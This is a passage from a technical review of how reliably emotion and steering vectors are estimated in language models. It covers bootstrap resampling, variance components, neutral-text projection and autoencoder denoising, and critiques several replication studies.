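or 0.84 in the example, although the original has a cosine of only 0.76 with the truth. Even a vector of pure noise would score 0.71. Values very close to 1 are still informative. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which looks for directions that stand for chemical properties in a model of molecules, reports median bootstrap cosines near 1 for almost all of them over 100 redraws. The paper also warns that such stability is no evidence against confounds.

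Leaving out one topic at a time shows where a vector's instability comes from. The researcher removes each topic in turn, recomputes the vector and records the shift. If every topic has the same number of stories, no recomputation is necessary, because the shift is

$$\hat v_{-t} - \hat v = \frac{\hat v - \hat v_t}{T-1}$$

where $\hat v_t$ is the vector from topic $t$ alone. A topic that moves the vector several times as far as the others deserves a reading. Perhaps half its "desperate" stories turn out to be about something else.

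Here too, the cosines themselves are nearly useless. Even with a reliability of 0.57, a vector computed from 29 of the thirty stories has an expected cosine of 0.99 with the full vector, and pure noise would give 0.98.

The omitted topic is more useful as a test. Researchers can compute the "desperate" vector without the eviction stories, then check whether "desperate" eviction stories still score higher than other eviction stories. If they score higher only when the eviction stories are used to compute the vector, the vector depends on details of that topic.

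The corpus that Sofroniew and colleagues built suits all these procedures, since every emotion has 12 stories on each of the same hundred topics. Two of their robustness checks test choices other than the stories. Their qualitative findings held without the neutral-text projection, and when they compared 14 layers, the pattern of similarities among emotions was fairly stable over much of the model. Both checks reuse the same stories, so they could miss a peculiarity of those stories.

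### Dividing the variance among topics, emotions and stories

A corpus with the same topics for every emotion also allows researchers to work out which part of the design causes the noise. Let there be $J$ emotions, $T$ topics and $m$ stories for each combination. Write $x_{eti}$ for the activation of story $i$ on emotion $e$ and topic $t$, and put a bar over $x$ for an average over the missing subscripts. Analysis of variance, with squared lengths in place of ordinary squares, uses three quantities:

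$$M_{\text{story}} = \frac{1}{JT(m-1)}\sum_{e,t,i} |x_{eti} - \bar x_{et}|^2$$

$$M_{\text{inter}} = \frac{m}{(J-1)(T-1)}\sum_{e,t} |\bar x_{et} - \bar x_e - \bar x_t + \bar x|^2$$

$$M_{\text{topic}} = \frac{mJ}{T-1}\sum_{t} |\bar x_t - \bar x|^2$$

$M_{\text{story}}$ measures how much stories differ when they share both emotion and topic. $M_{\text{inter}}$ measures how far a topic's effect changes from one emotion to another, and $M_{\text{topic}}$ how far topics differ overall. Each also contains the noise of the finer levels, which has to come off:

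- individual story: $M_{\text{story}}$
- emotion by topic: $(M_{\text{inter}} - M_{\text{story}})/m$
- topic: $(M_{\text{topic}} - M_{\text{inter}})/(mJ)$

Anthropic's design has 171 emotions, 100 topics and 12 stories. If the three quantities are 70, 190 and 41,230 in some unit, the components are 70 for the story, (190 − 70)/12 = 10 for emotion by topic, and (41,230 − 190)/2,052 = 20 for the topic. The proportions match those in the earlier illustration, so each emotion vector again has a squared error of about 0.0016 times the total variance, which is 0.158 here.

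The components also help in deciding which stories to write next. Another 1,200 stories per emotion would lower the squared error to 0.129 if they were on the old topics and to 0.079 if they were on a hundred new ones.

With one story per topic and emotion, the story and emotion-by-topic components can't be separated. The total error can still be estimated, because $M_{\text{inter}}/(Tm)$ contains both. In small corpora, subtraction sometimes gives a negative estimate for a component, which researchers usually set to zero. The estimates are averages over all emotions, but "surprised" may depend on the topic far more than "calm" does. For a claim about one emotion, it is therefore safer to use the bootstrap on that emotion's own vector.

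### Shuffling the emotion labels

Some agreement and some length would appear even if the emotion labels meant nothing. Shuffling the labels shows how much:

1. Within each topic, treat all the stories for one emotion as a block, and reassign the emotion names among the blocks at random.
2. Recompute the vector now called "desperate", its length and its split-half cosine.
3. Repeat a thousand times.
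4. Count the shuffles that match or exceed the real value, add 1, and divide by 1,001. This is the p-value, the probability of a value at least this high if the labels were arbitrary.

Moving whole blocks matters because stories with the same topic and emotion resemble each other. Shuffling stories one by one would separate similar stories and make the vectors from meaningless labels shorter than they should be.

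If the halves share nothing, the shuffled vectors should have split-half cosines around zero. An average well above zero means the procedure itself creates agreement between the halves. In the earlier example with ten shared topics, the shuffled vectors would still have split-half cosines of 0.46 or more.

Passing this test shows only that "desperate" stories differ from the average of the others. A vector for plain unpleasantness would pass too. A stricter version shuffles labels only between "desperate" and one similar emotion, such as "afraid", to test whether the difference between their vectors is longer than expected by chance. This version needs enough topics. With three, there are only eight ways to assign the two labels, and reversing every label leaves the length unchanged, so the p-value can't fall below 0.25.

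### How fast vectors settle down in practice

Plotting the cosine against the number of stories shows whether a collection is large enough that more stories would add little. For each of several sizes $k$, up to half the collection, the researcher draws two groups of $k$ stories with no story or topic in common, computes a vector from each, and takes the cosine between the two vectors. Averaging over many draws gives $c$. If the theory holds, the plot of $1/c - 1$ against $1/k$ is a straight line through the origin with slope $r$. For the thirty "desperate" stories, the cosines at 5, 10 and 15 stories should be about 0.18, 0.31 and 0.40.

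Braun's convergence figures for 36 behaviour datasets come from similar curves. One question in the datasets offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. Braun took activations from the 13th layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. Braun then compared the vector from all 500 question pairs with vectors from subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15, with 25 random draws at each size. The speed of convergence varied considerably between datasets.

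Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of both concept and comparison examples, and again the vectors grew more stable as the sets grew, in image, tabular, text and image-text models. They caution that a larger set of examples can still represent the concept badly. They drew their subsets from a fixed pool, so if they sampled without replacement, growing overlap between subsets may have contributed to the increase in stability.

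In their fitted curves for one layer of a text model, the variance of the difference in means fell towards zero as they added comparison examples. The variance of vectors from a trained logistic classifier instead approached a floor, which made up more than half of the variance beyond about 33 comparison examples. The training procedure may add randomness of its own. Extrapolating with the $1/n$ rule is therefore risky for vectors from a trained classifier.

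A vector's length also helps show whether it has converged, because noise makes a vector from few stories too long. In the "desperate" example, the 15-story vectors are about 1.58 times as long as the true vector, and the 30-story vector is about 1.32 times as long. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found the same pattern in steering vectors. As the number of contrasting examples grew, the raw difference between the two sides shrank, but steering improved. Noise could therefore mislead researchers who treat a long vector as evidence of a strong concept.

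### Agreement among single examples

Braun also tested whether he could use the training examples to predict how well a vector would steer the model. For each dataset, he computed a vector from 250 pairs and measured the cosine between that vector and each pair's activation difference. He then added the vector to the activations on 500 new questions and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the answer that matched the behaviour.

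Steering worked better where the single differences agreed with the vector. Agreement was high in the six datasets where steering worked best, while in the six worst the single differences were widely dispersed and some were at right angles to the vector. Over all 36 datasets, agreement correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions on which steering backfired. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

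This agreement is closely related to $r$. A single difference has an expected cosine of about $1/\sqrt{1+r}$ with the true vector and is about $\sqrt{1+r}$ times as long. Braun's single differences were around twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, which implies an $r$ of about 3 in the former and above 15 in the latter. Vectors for the more steerable datasets also converged faster, as expected if $r$ explains both results.

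Poor estimation is unlikely to be the main reason for the failures. With 250 pairs and an $r$ of 15, the estimated vector has a cosine of 0.97 with the true one, so more examples would barely change it. Braun suggests instead that no single direction fits some behaviours. Their examples point in different directions, so adding the average helps with some questions and hurts with others, even when that average is precise. The same could be true of an emotion. If the "desperate" stories about debt and those about unrequited love shifted activations in quite different directions, 1,200 stories would give a very stable average that described neither group well. This would show up in the cosines between single-topic vectors but not in split-half cosines.

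Small samples exaggerate this kind of agreement, because each example is part of the average it is compared with. For $n$ examples of pure noise, the expected cosine between an example and the average is $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.06 for 250 examples but 0.33 for nine. Comparing each example with the average of the others removes the effect.

### Stable vectors that point in different directions

Resampling measures only the variation that the design allows. In the workshop paper *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) trained vectors on the same datasets with seven types of prompt. Some ended in one of the two answers. Others began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or with five worked examples, and the rest combined these elements.

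With 5 to 30 training samples, vectors from one type of prompt varied so much that the variation hid real differences between the types. Braun and colleagues report that with 200 to 500 samples this variation disappeared and the vectors had cosines above 0.99. That is faster than one would expect for all the datasets, because two independent samples of 200 reach 0.99 only if $r$ is about 2 or less. The figure may apply only to the prompt types that converge fastest, or overlap between samples may have raised it.

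Cosines between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, although all the vectors came from the same questions. The lowest values occurred between prompts that included an answer and prompts that didn't. Braun and colleagues suggest that a model needs different computations to produce an answer than to continue after one. With 250 samples, noise alone could not lower a cosine to near 0.07. A researcher who had resampled within any one prompt type would have found a stable vector and might never have learned that a slightly different prompt gives a different one.

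When the prompt contained an instruction but no answer, ten pairs were enough for an average cosine above 0.95 in most datasets, which implies an $r$ of about 1. But no type of prompt clearly steered better than the others, so convergence speed did not show which vector was best. One likely reason for the fast convergence is that the instruction adds nearly the same words to every example on one side of the contrast. This shifts every difference in nearly the same way, as a confound would.

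### Noise from the stories and noise from the test items

Published confidence intervals often come from resampling, and they reflect only the variation in whatever was resampled. Suppose a team estimates a "desperate" vector and uses it to classify 10,000 messages, getting 67% right. Resampling the messages gives a standard error of about half a percentage point. Now suppose five other teams each wrote thirty stories of their own, and their vectors scored 61, 70, 66, 74 and 64% on the same messages. The standard deviation among these vectors is about 5 points, ten times as large. Testing on a million messages would shrink the standard error almost to nothing but would not reduce the variation among vectors.

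Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, estimated eight emotion vectors from 7,417 labelled texts, then compared how much ablating the emotion directions and ablating random directions harmed sentiment classification. They computed their intervals from 50,000 bootstrap samples of the test examples and the random controls, keeping the emotion vectors fixed. The intervals therefore indicate how the result might change with other test texts and other random directions, but they leave out the noise from extracting the vectors. Drawing more bootstrap samples would make the ends of the intervals more exact but would still leave out that noise.

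The omission may not matter much here. Each emotion has 927 texts on average, and with an $r$ of 20 the vectors would have a reliability of 0.98. But $r$ could be larger for these texts, and the rarest emotion could have far fewer than 927. Khan and colleagues could have included extraction noise with little extra work, because they already ran the emotion ablation separately against each of 50 random controls. Each run could have used vectors from a different redraw of the 7,417 texts.

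*Neural FOXP2* (2026), which describes a method for steering a model towards a particular language, uses two bootstraps. One re-estimates the set of steering directions and measures how far it rotates, and the other resamples the evaluation prompts. The paper combines the results into one weighted stability score. For an emotion vector, it would be more useful to report them separately, because an unstable vector calls for more stories and an unstable test result calls for more test items.

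A nested bootstrap estimates both the extraction noise and the noise from the choice of test items. The outer loop redraws topics and computes a new vector, and the inner loop redraws test items and scores them with that vector. The extraction noise is the variation between outer rounds minus the part contributed by the test items.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over several vectors when a result counts scores above a threshold. They divided 2,000 comparison examples into separate subsets, computed a vector and a share of positive results from each, and averaged the shares. The variance of the average fell as they used more subsets, even where a single more precise vector would have helped little. To estimate the direction itself, they recommend using as many examples as possible to compute one vector. A study that interprets an emotion vector and also reports how often replies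 score above zero on it might therefore need to divide its stories differently for each purpose.

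## Removing unwanted variation from a vector

Using more stories reduces sampling noise, but researchers often try to clean the existing vector instead. Cleaning can substitute for new stories only if it removes a larger share of the noise than of the emotion signal.

### What projection does to noise and signal

Neutral-text projection removes the part of an emotion vector that lies along the top principal components of activations on neutral text, using enough components to explain 50% of the variance. This assumes that whatever makes activations vary in neutral text has nothing to do with emotion.

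The projection removes the same directions from the error in the vector. Let $a$ be the share of the story-to-story variance that lies along the removed components, and $b$ the share of the true vector's squared length that does. The ratio $r$, which determines how many stories a reliable vector takes, becomes

$$r' = r\,\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

If stories vary in the same way as neutral texts, and the components account for exactly half the variance, $a$ is 0.5. Even if removing the components takes away none of the emotion, $r$ only halves, which has the same effect as doubling the number of stories. With nine stories and an initial $r$ of 36, the reliability would rise from 0.20 to 0.33.

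The projection usually removes some of the emotion too. In Hollowell's replication on Gemma 2 27B, it removed 18% of the variance of the 171 emotion vectors, which is roughly the average $b$ across emotions. If $a$ were 0.5, nine cleaned stories would give a vector about as reliable as 15 uncleaned ones. If the errors also lost only 18% of their variance, the cleaned vector would be no more reliable than the raw one.

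The gain can be much larger when a single component accounts for far more than half the variance, because the 50% rule then removes that whole component.

### Measured effects

Sofroniew and colleagues report that the projection removed some of the token-to-token fluctuation in their scores, although their qualitative findings didn't depend on this step. This fluctuation is a different problem from variation between samples of stories. The projection leaves the vector at right angles to the removed components, so they no longer affect the score of any text. Using more stories can't do this, because even a vector estimated from unlimited stories would keep its true share of those components, and their variation would still affect its score for every text.

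A comparison by Khan and colleagues suggests how much this can matter. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and took their texts from GoEmotions, a public collection of Reddit comments labelled for emotion. Each of the 7,417 comments they chose had exactly one of eight labels: joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear or disgust. They averaged activations over all the tokens of a comment and subtracted the mean of the other seven emotions' averages from each emotion's average. They computed the components for the projection from another 12,810 comments labelled "neutral".

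They tested raw and cleaned vectors on 879 other comments and measured the AUROC, the probability that a random comment with the emotion scores higher than a random comment without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. Averaged over emotions and layers, projection raised the AUROC from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one.

At the layer Khan and colleagues chose for their later experiments, the first neutral component explained 99.74% of the variance in the smaller model and 99.12% in the larger one. The 50% rule therefore removed only that component, as any threshold up to 99% would have. If emotional comments vary in the same way, the effective dimension of their noise is barely above 1.

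A direction this dominant can ruin the scores of an otherwise good vector. Suppose it accounts for 99.74% of the variance and a hundred other directions share the rest equally. If the emotion vector tilts only 3 degrees towards the dominant direction, the standard deviation of its scores becomes about ten times as large. Cleaning the vector removes the tilt, and much of the rise in AUROC may come from this rather than from a better estimate of the emotion.

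Khan and colleagues do not identify the component, but one possibility is that it reflects text length. Language models often produce a few very large activation values at the first token, and these affect the average over a text less as the text gets longer. The sentiment vector that Said and colleagues found to measure message length also came from activations averaged over tokens.

Projection did not consistently improve sentiment classification. Khan and colleagues trained classifiers to label texts as positive or negative from the eight emotion scores alone:

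| Model and test set | Accuracy, raw vectors | Accuracy, cleaned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 81.88% | 81.77% |
| 3B, film reviews | 79.13% | 78.21% |
| 0.5B, tweets | 88.66% | 87.99% |
| 3B, tweets | 90.70% | 90.09% |

The cleaned vectors did slightly worse in all four cases. This fits the explanation above, because a trained classifier can weight the eight raw scores so that a component they share cancels out. The raw scores already contained the information, and projection mainly made it visible to someone reading one score at a time.

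Projection changed the geometry much more than the accuracy. Khan and colleagues subtracted the average of the four negative emotion vectors from the average of the four positive ones, and compared the result with the difference in means between positive and negative tweets. Projection raised the cosine between these two vectors from 0.076 to 0.717 in the smaller model and from 0.166 to 0.664 in the larger one. A researcher who computed only the raw cosines might have concluded that emotion and sentiment are almost unrelated in these models.

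In Gemma 2 27B, where each vector came from 1,200 stories, projection gave a modest benefit. Hollowell correlated the positions of 45 emotions along the two main directions of the emotion vectors with human ratings. At the layer two-thirds of the way through the model, projection raised the correlation from 0.681 to 0.720 for valence and from 0.619 to 0.668 for arousal.

*Reading Between The Lines* applies the same rule with 250 neutral stories. On new stories, the cleaned vector for the correct emotion ranked 3.9th out of 23 on average, against 12th by chance. This shows that the cleaned vectors work, but only a comparison with the raw vectors would show whether the cleaning helped.

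### Noise in the neutral components

The components are estimates too. Suppose the leading component has a share $s$ of the variance of neutral text, and many other directions split the rest evenly. Its estimate from $n$ texts then has a cosine with the true component of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1-s}{s\,n}}}$$

| Share of the variance | Cosine with 40 neutral texts | Cosine with 500 neutral texts |
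|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.91 |

Forty texts are enough to find a dominant direction but not a weak one. They also distort the 50% rule, because forty points have at most 39 principal components. The largest 20 therefore always cover at least half the variance in the sample, even if half the variance of neutral text in general is spread over hundreds of directions. Van der Ben and colleagues had only forty neutral stories, so their projection may have removed real patterns or peculiarities of those stories, depending on how dominant the leading components were.

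Their recipe also differs from Anthropic's in that, as they describe it, they project the neutral components out of each emotion's raw average without first subtracting a comparison mean. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average text before looking for directions of variation, so the components needn't contain what all texts share, and most of that can remain in every vector. This would make raw cosines between emotions misleadingly high. It did not affect their correlations with valence, because they ran a second principal component analysis over the 171 emotion vectors, which subtracted their mean.

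With 500 neutral dialogues, the noise seems small enough for coarse results. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applied Anthropic's method to six Gemma 2 models and located the layer from which an emotion vector typically promotes its own emotion word in the model's vocabulary. When Hollowell redrew the neutral dialogues 500 times and repeated the projection, the layer was the 23rd every time in both 27B models.

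Hollowell resampled the stories to measure how much the correlations with human ratings varied, but kept the removed components fixed. The resulting standard deviations, about 0.003 for valence, therefore exclude noise from the neutral dialogues. A bootstrap that resamples both the stories and the dialogues would include it.

### Removing too little and too much

Neutral text may not vary in the ways that stories do. Anthropic's neutral dialogues can reveal variation in subject matter or formatting, but little in plot or narrative voice. Neutral stories would match the emotional stories more closely.

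Components estimated from neutral text would miss a confound that occurs only alongside emotion. If frightened characters have trembling hands and nobody in the neutral text does, the trembling stays in the "afraid" vector. Projecting out the neutral components can even increase its share of the vector by removing other things.

Projection can also remove part of the emotion. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the true "afraid" vector is (2, 0) and neutral text varies along (0.6, 0.8). Projection subtracts (0.72, 0.96) and leaves (1.28, −0.96), which has 36% less squared length and is turned by 37 degrees. Averaging over more stories would estimate this new direction more precisely but would not correct the turn. The split-half cosine would not detect it either. If the same projection removed 80% of the noise, $r$ would fall by more than two-thirds and the cosine would rise.

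Hollowell's results for embedding tables may be an example. An embedding table gives each token a fixed list of numbers before any layer runs, and he built emotion vectors from these lists alone. The 50% rule removed three components in every model. In the 2B and 9B models, this raised the correlation with human valence ratings from 0.03–0.07 to about 0.5. But in all six models it lowered the correlation with arousal, from 0.19–0.33 to 0.13–0.18. Hollowell thinks the removed components most likely encode token frequency, length and formatting, but he did not measure what they contain.

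Arousal could plausibly depend on features like sentence length and punctuation, since agitated prose may have shorter sentences and more exclamation marks. Another explanation is that the emotion vectors still contain the arousal information, but on a different component. Hollowell measured arousal on the second principal component, and removing three directions can change which component comes second. Regressing the arousal ratings on several components would help to distinguish these explanations.

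### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of many fixed directions, each multiplied by a number called a latent, most of which are zero for any given text. Zhao and colleagues use the latents to decide which parts of a concept vector to strengthen. Each latent gets the score

$$s_j = \frac{|\bar a_j^{+} - \bar a_j^{-}|}{\sigma_{j+}^2 + \sigma_{j-}^2}$$

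where $\bar a_j^{+}$ and $\bar a_j^{-}$ are its averages over texts with and without the concept, and the denominator adds its variances in the two groups. They multiply the $k$ latents with the highest scores by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, leave the others unchanged, and rebuild the activations. Since they also add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, the new difference in means is

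$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j\in \text{top } k}(\bar a_j^{+} - \bar a_j^{-})\,w_j$$

with $w_j$ the direction that belongs to latent $j$. The method therefore removes nothing. It adds a heavily weighted copy of the part of $v$ that the chosen latents account for, and the rest counts for less in proportion.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method by steering, with 50 prompts for each of six concepts: sycophancy, corrigibility, preference for immediate reward, and the content of Amazon reviews, political speeches and tweets. They defined the success rate as the percentage of outputs that went in the desired direction with steering, minus the percentage without it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the denoised difference in means had a higher success rate than the ordinary one on every concept, by 2 to 16 percentage points, with a median of 6 points, or three outputs out of 50. For Twitter sentiment, the concept closest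 to emotion, the rate rose from −2% to 2%. Denoising improved vectors from trained classifiers by 4 to 14 points.

The evidence for these gains is weak. A difference of 2 points is one output out of 50, and Zhao and colleagues tried seven values of $k$ and five of $m$ for each concept. If they picked the best combination on the same 50 prompts, some of the improvement is luck. For three concepts, they also strengthened latents outside the top $k$. Success usually fell, which supports their choice of latents, but in some cases it hardly changed.

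They did not test whether two samples of texts would give more similar vectors, and selecting latents could even add noise when there are few stories. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 latents. If each were active in a random half of all texts, on average one would perfectly separate nine "afraid" stories from nine "calm" ones by chance. Real latents are active less often, so perfect matches are rarer, but the method picks at least 50 latents. A fair reliability test would select the latents separately in each half of the stories.

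A consistent confound also separates the two sets well. If trembling hands appear in every "afraid" story and no "calm" one, a latent for trembling gets a high score, and the method multiplies it by up to 100.

### When centring removes the concept

Sometimes the instability comes from the estimator rather than the stories. *Two bugs in repeng*, a personal blog post by bamdad, describes such a case in repeng, an open-source library for making steering vectors. One of the library's methods takes the difference between the activations in each pair of prompts and returns the first principal component of these differences. The blogger kept the positive prompt fixed at "Tell me about oceans." and varied the negative prompt over a list of baseline words.

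The error follows from the algebra. If $p$ is the activation for the fixed prompt and $n_i$ the activation for the $i$-th negative prompt, the differences and their mean are

$$d_i = p - n_i, \qquad \bar d = p - \bar n$$

The mean $\bar d$ is the ordinary difference in means. Before it looks for directions of variation, principal component analysis centres the data:

$$d_i - \bar d = -(n_i - \bar n)$$

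The concept has dropped out completely, and the first component is simply the main direction in which the negative prompts vary.

The "calm" stories from the earlier example, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 3), show the effect. With a fixed "afraid" activation of (3, 3), the differences are (2, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 0), and their mean is (2, 0). After centring, the first principal component of the differences points along (1, 1), 45 degrees from the mean, and it would point the same way if the "afraid" activation were (100, −50). Without centring, the first component is within 5 degrees of (2, 0).

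In bamdad's measurements, the faulty vector had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with the main component of the negative prompts at every layer, as expected from the algebra. Its split-half stability was about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the difference in means. The 0.98 is probably too high, because both halves contained the same prompt about oceans, and a different prompt about oceans could have given a different vector.

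The algebra applies only when the positive example is the same in every pair. If both examples vary, the concept can remain after centring when its strength differs from pair to pair. But the first principal component is still the direction in which the differences vary most, which may not represent the concept.

The blogger also found that repeng could return different vectors for identical input. For activations with more than about 500 numbers, it used a randomised algorithm without fixing the random seed. For weak or abstract concepts, the cosine between vectors from different runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. In a resampling test, this variation would look like sampling noise, but adding more stories would not remove it. It can be detected by computing the vector twice from the same stories and checking whether the cosine is 1.

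## Changing the stories, the comparison set and the model

Resampling within one corpus shows how much a vector depends on particular stories, but not how much it depends on the writer, the comparison set or the model, which stay the same. Researchers have to change those to measure their effects. Most studies that do this judge the result by how well the layout of the whole set of emotion vectors matches human ratings of the emotion words for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is).

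### Two models reading two sets of stories

In a 2026 workshop paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, van der Ben and colleagues crossed two small open models with two sets of stories. The models were Apertus 8B, which is Swiss, and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Each wrote 1,539 stories, nine for each of Anthropic's 171 emotions, and each then read both sets. At every layer, the researchers ran a principal component analysis on the 171 vectors. They correlated the emotions' positions on the first component with valence ratings and their positions on the second with arousal ratings. The highest correlations were:

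| Model | Writer of the stories | Valence (layer) | Arousal (layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 (23) | 0.21 (1) |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 (31) | 0.45 (26) |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 (13) | 0.20 (40) |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 (16) | 0.43 (36) |

Changing the writer shifts the valence correlation by only 0.04 in either model, but it doubles the arousal correlation. The arousal correlation hardly depends on which model processes the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that cues about arousal are unevenly distributed between the two corpora.

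The low arousal correlations are close to what chance could produce, because each is the highest of 31 or 40 layers. The tables mark correlations of about 0.147 as significant at the 5% level, which implies that most or all of the 171 words had ratings. With that many words, if the second component were unrelated to arousal and the layers were independent, the highest of 31 correlations would reach 0.21 about one time in six, and the highest of 40 would reach 0.20 about one time in four. The real probabilities are lower because neighbouring layers resemble each other. But the positions of the peaks are also suspicious, since one is in the first layer recorded and the other is in the last. The correlations of 0.43 and 0.45 on Gemma's stories are far too high for chance to explain in this way.

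Each writer produced only one corpus, so the difference could come from the writers' habits or from the particular stories they happened to write. Noise could also hide arousal while leaving valence intact. With the illustrative $r$ of 36 and true emotion vectors of length 1, an average over nine stories has a squared error of 4. If one direction, perhaps one that tracks story length, accounts for 5% of the variation between stories, the errors along it have a variance of 0.2. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, valence accounts for about 27% of the variance among emotion vectors and arousal for about 14%, so the noisy direction would rank between them and push arousal from the second component to the third. With 1,200 stories per emotion, the error variance along that direction would be only 0.0015.

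Apertus's stories may be more exposed to this problem than Gemma's because they are longer (215 words on average, compared with 144) and vary more in length (65 to 665 words, compared with 81 to 298). This is only a guess, since neutral-text projection could have removed a length direction. Correlating arousal with the third and fourth components as well would help check it.

It would be more direct to compare the two "afraid" vectors that one model computes from the two corpora. Noise lowers the cosine between them, as it does between two emotions, and the same correction works. If $c_{AB}$ is the cosine between the vectors from corpora $A$ and $B$, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities, the cosine between the true vectors is about

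$$\frac{c_{AB}}{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}$$

If the reliabilities were 0.20 and 0.25, an observed cosine of 0.17 would imply a true cosine of 0.76. This estimate would be very rough for a single emotion with nine stories, but an average over all 171 emotions could be useful. Hollowell, whose stories all came from Claude, proposes a similar comparison with stories from a second model or from human writers.

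### Changes from layer to layer

The valence correlation differs greatly between layers, which the highest values don't show. In Gemma 4 E4B, the correlation on its own stories is 0.83 at layer 16 and 0.14 at layer 17. On Apertus's stories it falls at the same layer, from 0.75 to 0.13, so the drop almost certainly comes from the model rather than the stories. At layer 27, which is about as deep in the model as the layer Anthropic used, the correlations are 0.13 and 0.01, so a researcher who had looked only there would have concluded that Gemma 4 E4B has no valence axis.

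Apertus shows the opposite pattern. On Gemma's stories, its valence correlation is 0.20 at layer 20, 0.57 at layer 21 and above 0.7 from layer 22 on. Between layers 2 and 8, the correlation is almost constant, at 0.089 to 0.090 on Gemma's stories and 0.015 on Apertus's own stories. The emotions therefore seem to keep nearly the same positions on the first component from layer 2 to layer 8. A single dominant direction carried forward in the residual stream would produce this.

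When the correlation is low, valence may still be present but have moved to the second or third component because something else varies more at that layer.

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated the direction that best predicts valence at each layer and took cosines between layers. The direction was unstable across layers, which they say may be noise. That is plausible, because a model of this size has thousands of coordinates at each layer and there are only 171 emotion vectors to fit. Many different directions can therefore predict the ratings equally well, and small errors in the vectors can change which one results from the fit. If directions estimated from two halves of the corpus at the same layer differed as much as directions from different layers, noise would explain the instability without any change in how the model represents valence.

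### How precise the correlations are

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues report correlations of 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. They cover the 45 words on Anthropic's list that also appear in a set of human ratings from 1977. With so few words, the correlations are imprecise. The usual way to get an interval is to transform the correlation $\rho$ into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

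$$z = \frac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a correlation of 0.81 across 45 words, $z$ is 1.127 ± 0.302 (95% interval). Transformed back to correlations, the interval is 0.68 to 0.89. For arousal, it is 0.45 to 0.80.

All four of the highest valence correlations in the two small models lie within Claude's interval. For arousal, the correlations on Gemma's stories are near or just below the lower end of Claude's interval, and those on Apertus's stories are well below it.

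Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the words as independent. Near-synonyms have similar ratings and similar vectors, so the second of a pair adds little information. If the 45 words carried only as much information as 20 independent words, the intervals would widen to 0.57–0.92 for valence and 0.31–0.85 for arousal.

Hollowell resampled the same 45 words for Gemma 2 27B and got intervals of 0.54 to 0.85 around his valence correlation of 0.72, and 0.48 to 0.80 around his arousal correlation of 0.67. This method also treats the words as independent. Claude's correlations lie inside both intervals, so his results are compatible with both a perfect replication and moderate differences between the models.

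Hollowell still does not count arousal as replicated, because the result depends on choices that should not matter. When he repeated the principal component analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between the second component and arousal fell to 0.43, and in the middle half of the sets it ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. The correlation also depended on the layer. When he used a list of anchor emotions to fix the component's sign, the correlation was −0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31.

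The second component in Gemma 2 27B explains 13.4% of the variance, hardly more than the third, which explains 11.6%. When two shares are this close, a modest change in the emotion list can swap the components or mix them. At layer 31, the second and third components together predict arousal with a multiple correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the second alone. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found arousal on a mixture of the two, depending on the layer. Checking whether the second component matches arousal is therefore a somewhat arbitrary test of whether the model represents arousal.

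### Similar geometry from word embeddings

Sofroniew and colleagues present the geometry as a sanity check and do not treat these correlations as a surprising discovery. They expect that a simple text-embedding model applied to their stories, or even to the emotion words themselves, might reveal similar structure.

Hollowell replaced the activations with the static embeddings from Gemma 2 27B's embedding table and otherwise followed the same procedure on the same stories. The first component correlated with valence at 0.48, and "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.960. The full table of cosines among the 171 emotions had a similarity of 0.882 to the one from layer 31. Arousal was the exception, with a correlation of only 0.18.

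A static embedding doesn't take context into account, so it can't show who is frightened or whether a sentence says that someone is not frightened. An average of such embeddings reflects only which words a story contains and how often. Much of the emotion geometry, including a good part of the valence axis, can therefore come from vocabulary alone. The later layers add something, since both correlations are higher there. But we would need to test a particular vector on new text to tell whether it responds to a character's situation or to words that tend to appear in such stories.

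### Two unreviewed reproductions

Two self-published reports apply Anthropic's recipe to larger collections of stories. Neither correlates the components with human ratings.

*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, with 1,200 stories for each of the 171 emotions. It covers only the first part of Anthropic's paper, which identifies and validates the vectors. According to its summary, 9 of 11 criteria passed, but its table lists 10 passes and one failure. The failure was in steering, where the effect had the opposite sign from Anthropic's result.

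Hong's comparison with an earlier, smaller version is more informative about noise. That version used 30 emotions with 50 stories each, and Hong says its vectors had a cosine of 0.95 with those from the full version. If the two sets of stories were independent, this implies an $r$ of about 5, including the effect of shared topics. A vector from nine such stories would have a reliability of 0.63, much higher than the 0.20 implied by an $r$ of 36. But Hong mentions the cosine only in passing, without giving its spread across emotions or saying whether the versions shared any stories.

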